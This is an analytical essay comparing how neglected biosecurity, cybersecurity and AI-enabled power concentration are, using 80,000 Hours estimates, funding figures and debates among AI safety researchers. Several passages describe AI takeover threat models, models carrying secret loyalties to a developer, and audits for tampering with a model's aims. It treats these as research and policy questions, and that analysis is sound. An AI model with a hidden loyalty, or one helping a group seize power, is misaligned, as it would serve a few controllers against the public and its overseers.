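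*Three months in, evaluating three rationalist cases for Trump* reviewed the arguments of writers close to the rationalist movement who had supported Trump in 2024. Two of them, Richard Ngo and Richard Hanania, had expected others to restrain his worst impulses. Commenters on the essay credited Hanania with admitting his mistake, and one said that markets and forecasters had also failed to predict the second term. On the EA Forum's *Forecasting and estimation* page, a user reported ranking second on American democracy at Manifold, a prediction site, by being pessimistic about it, far ahead of most other traders.

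This evidence is thin, because one trader's ranking could be luck and nobody can know before 2028 whether the prediction about a third term is right. *American effective altruists should probably donate to political candidates* is very critical of Trump, but it allows that a reasonable person in December 2024 could have predicted a presidency that was mostly embarrassing, since his first term had gone much like an ordinary Republican one.

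Underestimating the danger is a mistake about importance, and correcting it doesn't make the field less crowded. But the mistake does weaken the assumption that others will respond in time and in proportion, which is part of the argument for leaving the defense of democracy to them. If well-informed people misjudged how fast things would change, the institutions responsible for responding may have misjudged it too.

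### What political scientists study

Political scientists know a great deal about how governments lose and keep power. Some compare successful coups with failed ones and study how rulers keep their own armies from turning on them. Others study democratic backsliding, in which elected leaders gradually weaken courts, elections and the press, or ask why some authoritarian governments survive for decades. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way coined the term "competitive authoritarianism" for governments that hold elections but tilt them heavily against the opposition. The research institute V-Dem classifies countries every year and rates about half of them as autocracies.

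Little of this work directly stops a leader from taking too much power. That depends on judges, election officials, lawyers, journalists and voters. Scholars can tell them what has worked elsewhere, but good research doesn't always suggest something a person could do. For example, *Questions about the neglectedness and tractability of this area* describes a study by the political scientists Scott Abramson and Sergio Montero, who found that autocracies are more likely to become democratic when democracies' economies are growing faster than those of autocracies. They attributed this mainly to leaders learning from other countries. Applying the finding would mean speeding up growth in democracies, which is far beyond the ability of a small movement. The commenter suggested promoting the idea that democracy is good for growth instead.

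Taeku Lee argued in his presidential address to the American Political Science Association, *Epistemic Institutions and the Populism Dilemma* (published April 2026), that the United States had passed from gradual backsliding into democratic breakdown. He noted that nearly every president of the association in the past decade had addressed some challenge or crisis of democracy, so the subject is not neglected within political science. But Lee thought that "many, maybe most, political scientists draw a bright line" between their own politics and the politics they study and teach, and he asked colleagues at least to debate whether to go beyond studying power. He offered no plan, and warned that his approach would not produce "quick, simple, or singular strategies" for restoring democratic institutions.

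Lee was urging his profession to change, so he had a reason to emphasise what it wasn't doing, and his "many, maybe most" is an impression. Not all political scientists would share his diagnosis. Rob Blair, who co-founded the Democratic Erosion Consortium, said on the podcast Trending Globally that he expected American democracy to keep deteriorating but thought a sudden collapse into autocracy very unlikely in the near future. Still, Lee would have had little reason to call for more practical engagement if most of his audience were already doing it.

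Lee also acknowledged his discipline's poor record of prediction. Political scientists did not foresee Barack Obama's victory in 2008, and they "sat mostly dumbfounded" again in 2016 when Trump defeated a large field of Republican rivals. Lee guessed that nearly all his colleagues would have declared Trump's career over after January 2021. This record is a reason for caution about relying on political scientists to raise the alarm, although the amateurs on the Forum did no better.

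Some research does reach people who can use it. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that non-violent movements tend to succeed once about 3.5% of a population joins them, or about 12 million people in the United States. Lee thought the organisers of the "No Kings" protests seemed to be aiming for that figure, and he put attendance at the second major protest, in October 2025, at around six million. Chenoweth had already cautioned in 2020 that 3.5% is not a magic number, and Lee added that reaching it does little to show whether a movement has the organisation to win.

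A funder should not count every political scientist as someone defending democracy, because only the part of their work that helps prevent authoritarian takeovers is relevant. On almost any plausible estimate, most of the people defending democracy are campaigners, lawyers and officials, so if the field is crowded, it is because of them. 80,000 Hours named political scientists first, although they are the less relevant group.

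It is harder to judge how much of either group's work would help against a seizure of power using advanced AI. Courts and protests worked against earlier would-be dictators partly because those men needed soldiers and officials to obey them. Lee discussed technology as one of five changes behind the breakdown he described. He mentioned artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most intellectual work, but set it aside to talk about misinformation.

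## AI-enabled power concentration: the reasons given for leaving it aside, and the later change

Advanced AI could give a small group unchecked power because it could replace the people rulers have always depended on. Soldiers can refuse orders, officials can stall and workers can strike, so even a dictator has to keep many people content. If AI systems did most of that work and obeyed whoever controlled them, this limit would weaken or disappear. This could happen without anything that looks like a coup. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described to 80,000 Hours a future in which elections continue and most people live on generous state payments, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. She was talking about future systems, and if AI stopped improving today, she would expect power to become no more concentrated than it has been at times in the past.

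*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a related process in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, without anyone setting out to seize power. That process could end with no human in charge. 80,000 Hours treats gradual disempowerment and power concentration as separate risks, though it acknowledges that many scenarios would involve both.

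### Critch's explanation in 2021

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, tried to explain in 2021 why his colleagues thought so little about power. He posted *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* on LessWrong, the main discussion site of the rationality community, which tries to improve human reasoning and produced much of the early writing about dangerous AI. He was concerned with struggles for power in general, not only a takeover by a small group, and with how powerful AI systems would interact when they served different people. He thought rationalists and effective altruists had become biased against both topics.

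The silence was partly deliberate. For a time, influential rationalists avoided asking whose values a powerful AI would serve, and Critch sometimes did the same. Much of the public discussion about AI's future then came from the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). People around it feared that talk of winners and losers would push companies and governments to compete over AI, or even go to war. Critch quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, who described having to defend a "vague sense of assumed common purpose" whenever someone asked "Friendly to who?" By 2021 Critch thought this reason no longer applied, because companies and governments were already competing and silence on LessWrong would not make OpenAI merge with DeepMind.

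Past arguments had also put researchers off the topic of power. As a graduate student in the early 2010s, Critch would tell people that AI might threaten humanity's existence, and they would ask who got to decide how safe it should be. He saw these questions as a way to avoid the subject and learned to resist them. He began to change his mind around 2015, and then met the same resistance from his colleagues.

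A dislike of politics made this worse. *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, one of the essays LessWrong users cite most, warns that people "go funny in the head" when they talk about politics. Critch suspected that it led some readers to avoid the subject, though it doesn't tell them to, and that the community had come to attract people who found politics unpleasant. At least five people he respected had told him they struggled to think about topics on which their friends or co-workers disagreed with them.

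Research habits were another reason for leaving power concentration aside. In 2015 MIRI published an agenda for aligning a single AI with a single user. This is a sensible place to start because it is the simplest case, but with only one user, nobody has to ask which user the AI should obey. Well-known researchers such as Andrew Ng were then comparing fear of advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars, and Critch speculated that MIRI's supporters defended its approach too strongly in response. Critch added that many people ignore a problem until they can see what a solution would look like. He thought researchers now treated conflict between groups this way, as people had treated alignment when MIRI first raised it.

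Critch labelled much of this as personal experience or speculation. But he had taken part in the avoidance, so he was in a better position to explain it than an outsider. When he listed the causes, he did not say that political scientists or other institutions already had the subject covered.

Of the causes Critch gave for staying away from the topic, fear of starting a race was a good reason while one small community had so much influence over the discussion, but discomfort with disagreement is never a good one.

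### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, replied that Critch had combined two activities. One is studying how conflict works and how it prevents people from getting things they all want. The other is working out how to shift the balance of power, then trying to do it. Christiano thought alignment researchers studied conflict a great deal but seldom tried to shift the balance of power. He roughly estimated that 10–20% of the work and discussion among effective altruists and rationalists dealt with situations involving several AIs, compared with under 2% of papers at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine learning conference.

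He defended the imbalance as deliberate. He wanted to put "win-wins" first, above all reducing the chance of a catastrophe in which "no one gets what they want". He said that conversations about alignment outside the alignment community are under heavy pressure to become arguments about who should have power. In his experience, such arguments derailed these conversations perhaps ten times as often as discussion of conflict did. He was sympathetic to both activities, but thought there was a stronger altruistic case for studying conflict more.

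Critch accepted the comparison with machine learning researchers but thought it was too low a standard. The people who will shape the future are very good at gaining power, and he thought his community understood power less well than those people and tended to look down on their skill. He also suggested that a reluctance to do politics could become a reluctance to think about it, because people who fear manipulation avoid those trying to shift power and then avoid the subject altogether.

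Christiano's distinction helps in judging later work. A campaign to take AI away from a particular president or company tries to shift power, and somebody loses if it succeeds. Checking that a model has no hidden loyalty to its developer's chief executive protects almost everyone, including most other powerful people. Much of what 80,000 Hours now recommends is closer to this kind of checking, so a researcher who put shared gains first could have worked on it in 2021 without changing their principles. Christiano's reply gave no reason against such work and did not argue from crowding.

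### Davidson's explanation in 2025

In April 2025 Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), which examined how a small group could use AI to seize power and what might prevent it. Tom Davidson discussed the subject that month with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Wiblin pointed out that the danger was closely related to the familiar worry about AI seizing power for itself, and asked why people had given it so little thought.

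Davidson called the problem "surprisingly neglected". Carl Shulman had been talking about it for a few years and Lukas Finnveden had done research on it, but very few people worked on it full time. He suggested three reasons:

- **Likelihood.** People who thought about superhuman AI expected it to be very hard to align, so a takeover by the AI itself seemed likelier than a takeover by whoever controlled it.
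- **Severity.** An AI with alien values might kill everyone or leave a future with nothing of value in it. Even a selfish dictator would have far more resources than he could use on himself, and might do something good with the rest.
- **Polarisation.** Talk of human takeovers could turn into accusations against individuals, whereas it is easy to unite people behind keeping humanity in control of AI.

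He was describing what others had probably thought, and he only partly agreed with them. He thought the worry about polarisation was reasonable, but believed people could unite behind AI that protects democracy and individual rights. He thought comparing severity was more complicated than it looked, with some reasons to expect human takeover to be worse. As for likelihood, he was more optimistic about alignment than many of his colleagues, which had made him more interested in human takeover, since solving alignment doesn't prevent it. He also thought a secret loyalty was technically more plausible than a secret agenda that arises by accident in training, because someone would be working hard to install and conceal the loyalty.

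Davidson did not include political science among his reasons. He used some of its findings, mentioning more than 200 successful military coups in the second half of the twentieth century and the loss of democracy in Venezuela, but he didn't suggest that anyone had left the problem to the scholars who study such events. The one established field he discussed was research on AI and authoritarianism, which he described as "mostly not focused on power grabs in particular". He counted only AI-specific work, and did so strictly, leaving out people who study how AI could undermine democracy even though he listed the gradual removal of checks and balances as one route to a takeover.

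A problem's importance depends partly on its likelihood and severity, so revising either estimate can greatly change how it compares with other problems. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives an AI takeover a probability of 30% and thinks it would destroy all the value of the future. The same person gives a human takeover a probability of 3% and thinks it would destroy half. The expected losses are 30% and 1.5%, so AI takeover is 20 times as important. If the person then becomes more hopeful about alignment and puts both probabilities at 5%, AI takeover is only twice as important, even though the number of people working on each problem has not changed.

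Even a ratio of 20 wouldn't settle which problem to work on. If returns are logarithmic and the two problems are equally tractable, an extra person does more good on human takeover once AI takeover has more than 20 times as many people working on it. Davidson did not mention anyone making this comparison. If no one did, people used neglectedness too little, since an AI-specific count of the people working on the problem might have led them to enter the field sooner.

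The interview also suggests a cause that Davidson didn't list. Many people in AI safety wanted to restrict access to powerful models, and some wanted a single central project to develop them, to reduce misuse and racing. Both policies give fewer people control of AI. Wiblin acknowledged that advocates of open-source AI had warned about centralised power and had received little sympathy from him or others worried about AI risk. Davidson thought careful targeting of restrictions could often avoid the conflict. For example, developers could completely block help with biological weapons while giving legislators, judges and rival parties access to the same strategic advice.

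### How 80,000 Hours counted the work

In 2024, 80,000 Hours had published an overview of a related danger, stable totalitarianism. Although the problem was neglected, the organisation ranked it below its top priorities because it seemed less likely than other catastrophes. It roughly calculated the risk at below 1% over about the next century. One input was a 5% chance that a dictator who tried to entrench a regime permanently would succeed, assuming that the technology made it possible. The organisation was very unsure of these numbers.

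80,000 Hours estimated that organisations protecting democratic institutions spend $10–100 million a year, but it also considered a much wider count. Most countries would suffer from the rise of a permanent totalitarian superpower, so the wider count could include part of NATO's military spending, which was almost $1.2 trillion in 2023. Including 0.1% of that would add about $1.2 billion, roughly 12 times the top of the narrower estimate. 80,000 Hours accepted that if even a small fraction of this money were well spent, additional work would look much less valuable. It set the wider count aside because it believed that hardly any of these institutions were watching for the developments that could lead to the worst outcomes. It was therefore judging that little of their work carries over to this problem, and it presented this as its own view without examining what the institutions do.

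80,000 Hours soon came to rate the political risk from AI more highly after the Forethought report. Its short profile, *AI-enabled power grabs*, drew largely on that report. A longer profile, *Extreme power concentration*, with figures from September 2025, gives the problem the organisation's highest rating. Hadshar wrote the longer profile and had co-written the report, so the rating is not independent support for Forethought's view.

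In the longer profile, 80,000 Hours acknowledges that "lots of people" in governments, the legal system, academia and civil society work on power concentration in general. But it knows of only "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" who work on AI-enabled power concentration, and even fewer who do so full time. It had counted work on pandemics in much the same way.

| Problem | Wider effort that 80,000 Hours acknowledges | Part that it considers neglected |
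|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic pandemics | About $130 billion spent on preventing and mitigating outbreaks | Work on the most catastrophic pandemics |
| Permanent totalitarian rule | Human rights and democracy groups, diplomats, armed forces | Work on regimes that could last for millennia |
| AI-enabled power concentration | Governments, the legal system, academia, civil society | Work on the risk from AI |
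| Decline of liberal democracy | Political scientists, policymakers, politicians, historians | A few topics, such as election security |

Liberal democracy was the only area for which 80,000 Hours gave the size of the whole field as a reason for a lower ranking. When it assessed AI-enabled power concentration directly, it used a narrow count, as it had for biosecurity.

This time, however, 80,000 Hours was less careful to account for ordinary work that also helps with the problem. Lewis's total for catastrophic pandemics included an estimate of the help from ordinary biosecurity work, but the power profile has no such estimate. 80,000 Hours usually allows for this help in the tractability score instead, but did not do so here because it considers the problem so neglected that nobody can yet tell how tractable it is. The work of courts, journalists and election officials therefore affects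 neither the neglectedness judgment nor the tractability judgment. If much of that work helps, "a few dozen people" greatly understates the effort.

Despite the high rating, 80,000 Hours advised most people to keep the risk in mind but not to work on it directly for now. It worried that publicity could give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or lead some to try because they expect others to. Limits on companies might also make it easier for government officials to take too much control. It recommended milder language and considered "power grabs" more provocative than "power concentration", which may explain why the longer profile has a different title. Davidson's concern about polarisation therefore remained, but as advice on how to do the work. Safety funders entered biosecurity even though research in that field carries a comparable danger.

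80,000 Hours also considered whether concentrated power might be useful. A sole AI developer would face no competitive pressure to neglect safety, and fewer people would have access to tools for making bioweapons. It concluded that there are other ways to manage those risks, and that a contest for sole control could itself make people reckless. Some measures help with both power concentration and misaligned AI. For example, an audit that looks for tampering with a model's aims could reveal either a hidden loyalty to a person or goals that no one intended.

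### New funders and researchers

AI-driven power concentration was not entirely neglected before the Forethought report appeared. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, had already run a grant programme on it. Northwestern University's notice, *Future of Life Institute's "How to Mitigate AI-Driven Power Concentration"*, lists a deadline of September 2024 and a total of up to $4 million. One of the projects is an index of how AI helps to concentrate power under every type of government, including mature democracies. Political scientists already classify governments every year, and this project adds AI to that work.

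In September 2025 that was still the only public grant round that 80,000 Hours knew of, although more money was available privately. Interest then grew among the funders who had supported biosecurity and AI security. When Hadshar announced her profile in *New 80k problem profile*, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving commented that the risk seemed at least as great as that of AI takeover. The grantmaker was not sure that the community's historical focus on misalignment "has held up" and hoped that ten times as many people would be doing useful work on power concentration in 2027. These were one employee's views, but the comment also invited applications for career funding.

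Hadshar warned against treating her profile as a consensus. Some of the people she consulted feared a company's chief executive most, while others feared a head of state. They also disagreed about whether the main danger was ambitious individuals or economic forces, and whether it made sense to separate human takeover from AI takeover. A funder counting the people who work on the problem needs an answer to that last question, because many alignment researchers would be included if the two problems were one.

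Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)* offered newcomers funding, advice and practical help until February 2026, and encouraged people to apply even without relevant expertise or a project in mind. Longview Philanthropy's larger *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* followed, closing on 2 July 2026. It invited applications in twelve areas, including ways to detect secret loyalties, oversight of AI in government and protection against mass surveillance. Longview expected typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year. It also offered to pay for post-doctoral positions and for academics to take time away from teaching, so it was recruiting from universities much as AI safety researchers had recruited virologists.

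A programme officer at Longview Philanthropy described power concentration as perhaps "one of the most important and neglected problems the world faces". Yet Longview acknowledged in its call for proposals that most of the twelve areas "already have active research communities". It wanted to push those communities to take seriously the prospect of much more capable AI, the same kind of steering that Lewis had favoured in biosecurity. Longview also refused to consider proposals that were partisan or aimed to influence elections, which kept it closer to the shared gains that Christiano preferred.

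By late 2026 there was also technical research. *PowerBench* (2026) tests how far language models help a user who wants to shift power, and whether the help depends on the user's nationality or language. Such a test is useful in practice because Anthropic's policies prohibit its models from assisting the illegitimate concentration of power, and OpenAI has a rule against eroding civic participation. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) examines how AI could weaken civilian control of the state, drawing on political scientists' research into coups and democratic backsliding. The people now entering the field use that political science as a resource and do not take it as a sign that the work is done.

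Estimates of the danger have become more specific but hardly more certain. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argued that a world relying on AI for its defence would be in an "extremely precarious" position even without misalignment. In November 2026 Forethought's newsletter carried an estimate that fewer than 25 people would end up controlling the future. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) put the probability at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment. Someone who gives each of those conditions even odds would put the overall probability by that route at about 6%. This is well above the under 1% that 80,000 Hours gave for stable totalitarianism, but the two estimates describe different events, and both rest largely on guesswork.

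A February 2026 survey shows how far opinion had moved among leading figures in AI safety and existential risk whom the Centre for Effective Altruism had invited to a conference. Of the 59 who agreed to share their answers, 43 wanted the community to put more effort into AI-enabled human takeover. One respondent thought the community could put less into AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it, but wanted to put more into authoritarian risks because they expected those to come from the same agencies. This respondent used the argument that others already work on a problem to favour work on political power over biosecurity.

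The survey is weak evidence about the wider field. A critic objected that the organisers had selected people with similar views, and that prominent members of the community had promoted this problem in memos that many attendees read beforehand. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had made those memos prominent, and that many respondents would have thought about the question in advance.

### Was the change well argued?

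*Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026) found that longtermists had published little to justify their new interest in power concentration, with a paper by Will MacAskill as the notable exception. Hutchinson saw a clear reason for their earlier focus on extinction, which is that extinction is permanent, while most attempts to influence the distant future fade within years or centuries. A dictatorship may not be permanent, since dictators die and new technologies upset the balance of power.

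She asked people why they had changed their minds and heard several good reasons. Alignment looked more promising than it had ten years earlier, and more people were working on it, so each additional person might add less. AI was improving quickly enough that governments might not adapt in time, but slowly enough for ambitious people to see an opportunity and plan for it. American government also seemed less respectful of the separation of powers than people had expected at this stage.

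Other causes might explain the change without justifying it. Turmoil on OpenAI's board had made the struggle for control of AI companies vivid. Many potential allies also found dictatorship more believable than extinction, which gave longtermists an incentive to emphasise the risk of dictatorship. Hutchinson gave power concentration somewhat more priority than before, but was nervous that she was following a general mood without fully understanding the reasons for it.

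MacAskill, who helped to found Forethought, answered that AI safety was mostly not about extinction in the first place. He expected that in most cases where AI disempowers humanity, humans would survive and AI would spread through space, so the question was who or what would guide the future. He estimated a less than 1% chance that an event before 2100 would prevent life from Earth ever reaching the stars, and a more than 50% chance that one would meaningfully change the long-term value of civilisation. Another commenter objected that there were compelling arguments that disempowerment would most likely lead to extinction. If that is right, Hutchinson's reason for the old focus still largely holds.

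MacAskill also cited neglectedness. He thought the effective altruism and AI safety communities still put far more money and labour into AI safety than into human power concentration, and that the shift was partly a correction. This is a sound reason to move people now, but it would have been at least as good in 2021, when the field had no public grant programme and Critch could not get his colleagues interested. Neglectedness alone therefore cannot explain the timing of the change. Greater optimism about alignment and greater alarm about American politics fit it better.

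## People and money in each area, counted in the same two ways

Power concentration has the fewest people and the least money of the three areas in the AI-specific count. It could have the least or the most of both in the whole-field count, depending on how much of government is included in the field.

### Biosecurity

80,000 Hours relies on an April 2024 estimate that the world spends about $130 billion a year on biosecurity, which is 1.3% of the roughly $10 trillion it spends on health. The estimate could easily be two or three times too high or too low, and the error could be larger under a different definition of biosecurity.

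American budget totals vary widely depending on what they include. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), from the federal agency that leads preparations for health emergencies, gives $6.7 billion for civilian vaccines, drugs and related work in 2025, including protection against chemical and nuclear threats but excluding military programmes. The Office of Management and Budget's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023) puts the president's request for 2023 at about $11 billion across 16 departments and agencies, excluding emergency money for COVID-19. The trade magazine Leader's Edge (2025) puts the combined funding of the main federal organisations at over $20 billion in 2024, when they employed tens of thousands of people. 80,000 Hours' figure of $27 billion for 2026 is four times ASPR's.

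According to Leader's Edge, the Trump administration began cutting or eliminating many of these programmes in early 2025. The total for countermeasures hardly changed, since the president again requested $6.7 billion for 2026. But the request would cut advanced development by 17% and the national stockpile by almost a quarter, while giving the National Institutes of Health 23% more. A count of the whole field doesn't show this shift from finished products towards earlier research.

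ASPR estimates that the agencies need $66.9 billion over the five years to 2029, and that budgets held at the 2026 level would cover about half of it. An agency has reason to set its needs high, and ASPR did not weigh other demands on the budget. Still, a large field can have many known but unfunded tasks. The logarithmic formula leaves this out because it is based on the resources already in use, not on how much work remains.

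Budgets are also a poor measure of the quality or purpose of the work. By March 2026, ASPR's development arm had supported products that won 110 approvals, licences and clearances from the US drug regulator. It is unknown how many of these products would help against a virus designed to evade them. Most of them limit an outbreak after it starts. The countermeasures budget doesn't cover screening DNA orders or testing AI models, which are attempts to prevent an outbreak.

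The nearest figure for the AI-specific count is 80,000 Hours' estimate that the efforts that seem most effective against worst-case pandemics likely receive under $100 million a year. It is an imperfect substitute because it includes work that has little to do with AI, such as research on the dangers of mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules), and probably leaves out what AI companies spend on testing their own models. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants have totaled over $260 million since 2015, or roughly $24 million a year, well under that limit. If each worker costs $200,000 a year including overheads, $100 million would pay for 500 people.

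### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity spending is easier to count because analysts sell market forecasts. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory company, estimated that the world spent $193 billion on information security in 2024 and projected $213 billion for 2025. Its forecast for 2026 rose from $240 billion in July 2025 to $244 billion that September (Upadhyay, Canales and colleagues, 2025, *Forecast*), and then to $247.5 billion in September 2026 (Software Strategies Blog). The total increase was about 3%, far less than the fourfold spread among American biosecurity budgets.

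The cybersecurity workforce was about 5.5 million people in 2024. ASIS International's *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic, Build Non-Technical Skill Sets* takes that number from ISC2, a professional certification body that surveyed 15,852 practitioners and managers. A year later ISC2 declined for the first time to estimate how many more workers the world needed. MeriTalk's *ISC2 report cyber experts say they need skills more than headcount* explains that respondents considered skills shortages more serious than staff shortages. In the same survey, 59% reported critical or significant skills gaps in their teams, so even in the industry's own view headcounts are a poor measure of how much security people provide.

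The two AI-specific counts are very different. Gartner (2026) forecasts that organisations will spend $2.8 billion in 2026 on products for securing AI, which would pay for about 14,000 people at $200,000 per worker. Chaver's shortlist of security work related to advanced AI totals 308 to 430 contributors, or fewer if some people work in more than one of her areas.

The two counts measure different work. Gartner's covers companies protecting the AI they use. It includes $508 million for securing AI applications and $433 million for controlling how AI is used, and nearly half of the total falls into a category labelled "other". Software that stops customers from tricking a bank's chatbot does little to keep a state from stealing a model's weights or to protect a power station from an AI-enabled attack. Chaver counted people working on problems like these last two. For AI-enabled attacks, her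 figures for measuring what models can do and for securing critical infrastructure add up to 220–280 people.

Her count is closer to what safety funders had in mind, but the commercial market is growing fast enough to matter if its products help with the worst cases. Gartner expects it to grow by 69% in 2027, to $4.8 billion, and to reach almost $7.7 billion in 2028. If returns are logarithmic, 69% growth would make an extra dollar about 41% less valuable within a year.

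### Political power

80,000 Hours gives no number for the "lots of people" who work on power concentration generally. In 2024 it estimated spending at $10–100 million a year for human rights and democracy work. That estimate leaves out most political spending, including campaign donations. Adding the 0.1% of NATO's budget that 80,000 Hours considered but left out would bring the total to about $1.3 billion.

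The estimate also predates the American foreign aid cuts of 2025. If the field's money halved, an extra dollar would achieve twice as much. On the 80,000 Hours scale, that would add only 0.6 points.

The AI-specific count starts with the "few dozen people" 80,000 Hours knew of in September 2025. 80,000 Hours named six groups that had worked on the problem or were interested in it, including Forethought, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Most of the six also work on other things. The Future of Life Institute's grant round offered up to $4 million in total, not per year.

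The field has grown since then, but it is uncertain by how much. Forty people at $200,000 each would cost $8 million a year. One typical grant in each of the twelve areas in Longview Philanthropy's 2026 call for proposals would add between $1.2 million and $24 million a year. A reasonable guess for 2026 is therefore $10 million a year, though the true figure could be anywhere from about $3 million to $30 million.

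80,000 Hours cites a 2025 estimate of about 1,100 full-time AI safety researchers, 600 of them technical. The total is roughly 27 times the 40 people assumed to work on power concentration. The earlier example with invented numbers treated AI takeover as 20 times as important as human takeover. With that ratio, if the two problems were equally tractable and all 1,100 researchers worked on AI takeover, an extra person would still do slightly more good working on human takeover.

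### How the ranking changes

| Field | Whole field: people | Whole field: money a year | AI-specific part: people | AI-specific part: money a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Tens of thousands in US federal organisations alone (2024, Leader's Edge) | About $130 billion (2024 estimate, 80,000 Hours) | Up to 500 (converted from money) | Likely under $100 million (estimate, 80,000 Hours); worst-case pandemics, with or without AI |
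| Cybersecurity | 5.5 million (2024 survey estimate, ASIS International) | $247.5 billion (2026 forecast, Software Strategies Blog) | 220–280 on AI-enabled attacks (estimate, Chaver) | $2.8 billion (2026 forecast, Gartner); companies securing their own AI |
| Political power | "Lots" (80,000 Hours) | $10–100 million for human rights and democracy work (2024 estimate, 80,000 Hours) | A few dozen (2025, 80,000 Hours) | About $10 million (guess for 2026) |

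Measured by money, cybersecurity is the most crowded area and political power the least, whether we count whole fields or only AI-specific work. But the gaps differ greatly between the two counts. Biosecurity as a whole receives at least 1,300 times as much as the human rights and democracy work in 80,000 Hours' estimate, a difference of 6.2 points on 80,000 Hours' scale. On the AI-specific count, biosecurity receives at most ten times as much as political power, a difference of 2 points. Biosecurity looks much less crowded when only AI-specific work is counted.

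By number of people, biosecurity and cybersecurity might swap ranks on the AI-specific count, since 500 is only an upper limit for biosecurity. Power concentration still ranks last, with about a sixth as many people working on it as on AI-enabled cyberattacks.

The order changes if the political field includes courts, election offices, parliaments and the press. These cost far more than $100 million a year, and a broad enough definition would make politics the most crowded of the three fields. People who call politics crowded probably have this broader field in mind. But an equally broad definition of biosecurity would include hospitals and sanitation, and spending on it could approach the $10 trillion the world spends on health.

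These figures date from 2024 to 2026, after people had decided which fields to enter or avoid. In 2021, when Critch asked why his colleagues ignored power, nobody had published a headcount like the one from 80,000 Hours. Current numbers help test whether crowding would have been a good reason to stay out of politics, but they can't show whether anyone believed it was at the time.

### Adding the carry-over

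The AI-specific count is fair only if the established field's other work doesn't help with the AI-specific part. The next table relaxes that assumption by adding 1% or 10% of each whole field's money to the direct spending. It uses direct spending of $100 million for biosecurity, $2.8 billion for cybersecurity and $10 million for power concentration. The last two columns use the top of 80,000 Hours' estimate for political work and the wider total that includes part of NATO's budget.

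| Carry-over | AI-enabled bioweapons | AI-enabled cyberattacks | Power concentration, $100 million field | Power concentration, $1.3 billion field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| 1% | $1.4 billion | $5.3 billion | $11 million | $23 million |
| 10% | $13 billion | $28 billion | $20 million | $140 million |

A carry-over of 1% makes AI-enabled bioweapons look 14 times as crowded, because 1% of $130 billion is far more than the direct spending. The same carry-over barely changes the figure for power concentration.

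There is some evidence about the right rate for biosecurity. 80,000 Hours now cites Lewis's estimate that spending on catastrophic pandemics, weighted by relevance, is $1–10 billion. Out of $130 billion, that implies a carry-over rate of 0.8% to 8%. The rate could be higher for American countermeasures. About 65% of the money that ASPR says the agencies need would go to emerging infectious diseases and to tools that work against several threats. The rate for this budget is at most 65%, because some of that money would pay for influenza products that don't work against other viruses.

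The rate for cybersecurity is probably higher than for biosecurity, at least for ordinary criminal attacks, because a repaired flaw in a hospital's software stays repaired whether the next attacker is a person or an AI. The rate is lower for containing an AI that its developer cannot trust.

### How much of political science would have to carry over

Suppose that 40 people work on AI-enabled power concentration and 250 on AI-enabled cyberattacks, the middle of Chaver's range. For the two to look equally crowded, the political field would have to contribute the equivalent of 210 people, plus enough to match whatever the cybersecurity industry contributes. If N is the number of people in the political field, p is its carry-over and c is the carry-over from cybersecurity, then:

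40 + p × N = 250 + c × 5,500,000

N is unknown, so the table uses three assumed sizes. The smallest might match the membership of a large professional association of political scientists. The largest would have to include many judges, lawyers, journalists and election officials.

| Assumed size of political field | Carry-over needed if cybersecurity's is 0% | If it is 0.1% | If it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
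| 10,000 | 2.1% | 57% | Impossible |
| 100,000 | 0.21% | 5.7% | 55% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 0.6% | 5.5% |

The first column offers the strongest argument that power concentration is crowded. If only 2.1% of the work of 10,000 political scientists helps to prevent an AI-enabled seizure of power, the problem already gets as much effective effort as AI-enabled cyberattacks do when only AI-specific work is counted. Political scientists know a lot about coups and democratic backsliding, so 2.1% isn't an extravagant claim.

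But that comparison counts indirect help from political science and leaves out indirect help from cybersecurity. If 1% of the security industry's work also counts, cybersecurity would still have more people than power concentration, even if all the work of 10,000 political scientists were relevant. If the same share of work counts in both fields, power concentration would look as crowded as cybersecurity only if the political field had more than 5.5 million people. A broad enough definition of that field could include that many, but political scientists would be a tiny part of it.

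The comparison with AI-enabled bioweapons has to use money because the table has no worldwide headcount for biosecurity. If biosecurity's carry-over is zero, a political field of $100 million would need a carry-over of 90% to match the spending on AI-enabled bioweapons, and a field of $1.3 billion would need 7%. If biosecurity's carry-over is 1%, neither of those fields is large enough, even at 100%, and a field of $10 billion would need 14%.

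These results depend on a very small number of people. In a field of 40 people, returns may still be increasing, so an extra person might achieve less than the formula predicts. The count could also change quickly. One Coefficient Giving grantmaker hoped that ten times as many people would work on power concentration in 2027. That would be about 400, more than Chaver found working on AI-enabled attacks.

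AI safety research may carry over to work on power concentration as much as political science does. 80,000 Hours recommends auditing models for secret loyalties and tightening security inside AI companies, and people already do similar work for other reasons. Chaver counted 30–50 people protecting models from tampering, and including them alone could roughly double the figure for power concentration. If 10% of the work of the 1,100 AI safety researchers also helped, it would add the equivalent of 110 people, slightly more than the 100 added by 1% of the work of 10,000 political scientists.

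## Whether the differences between the fields justify the different treatment

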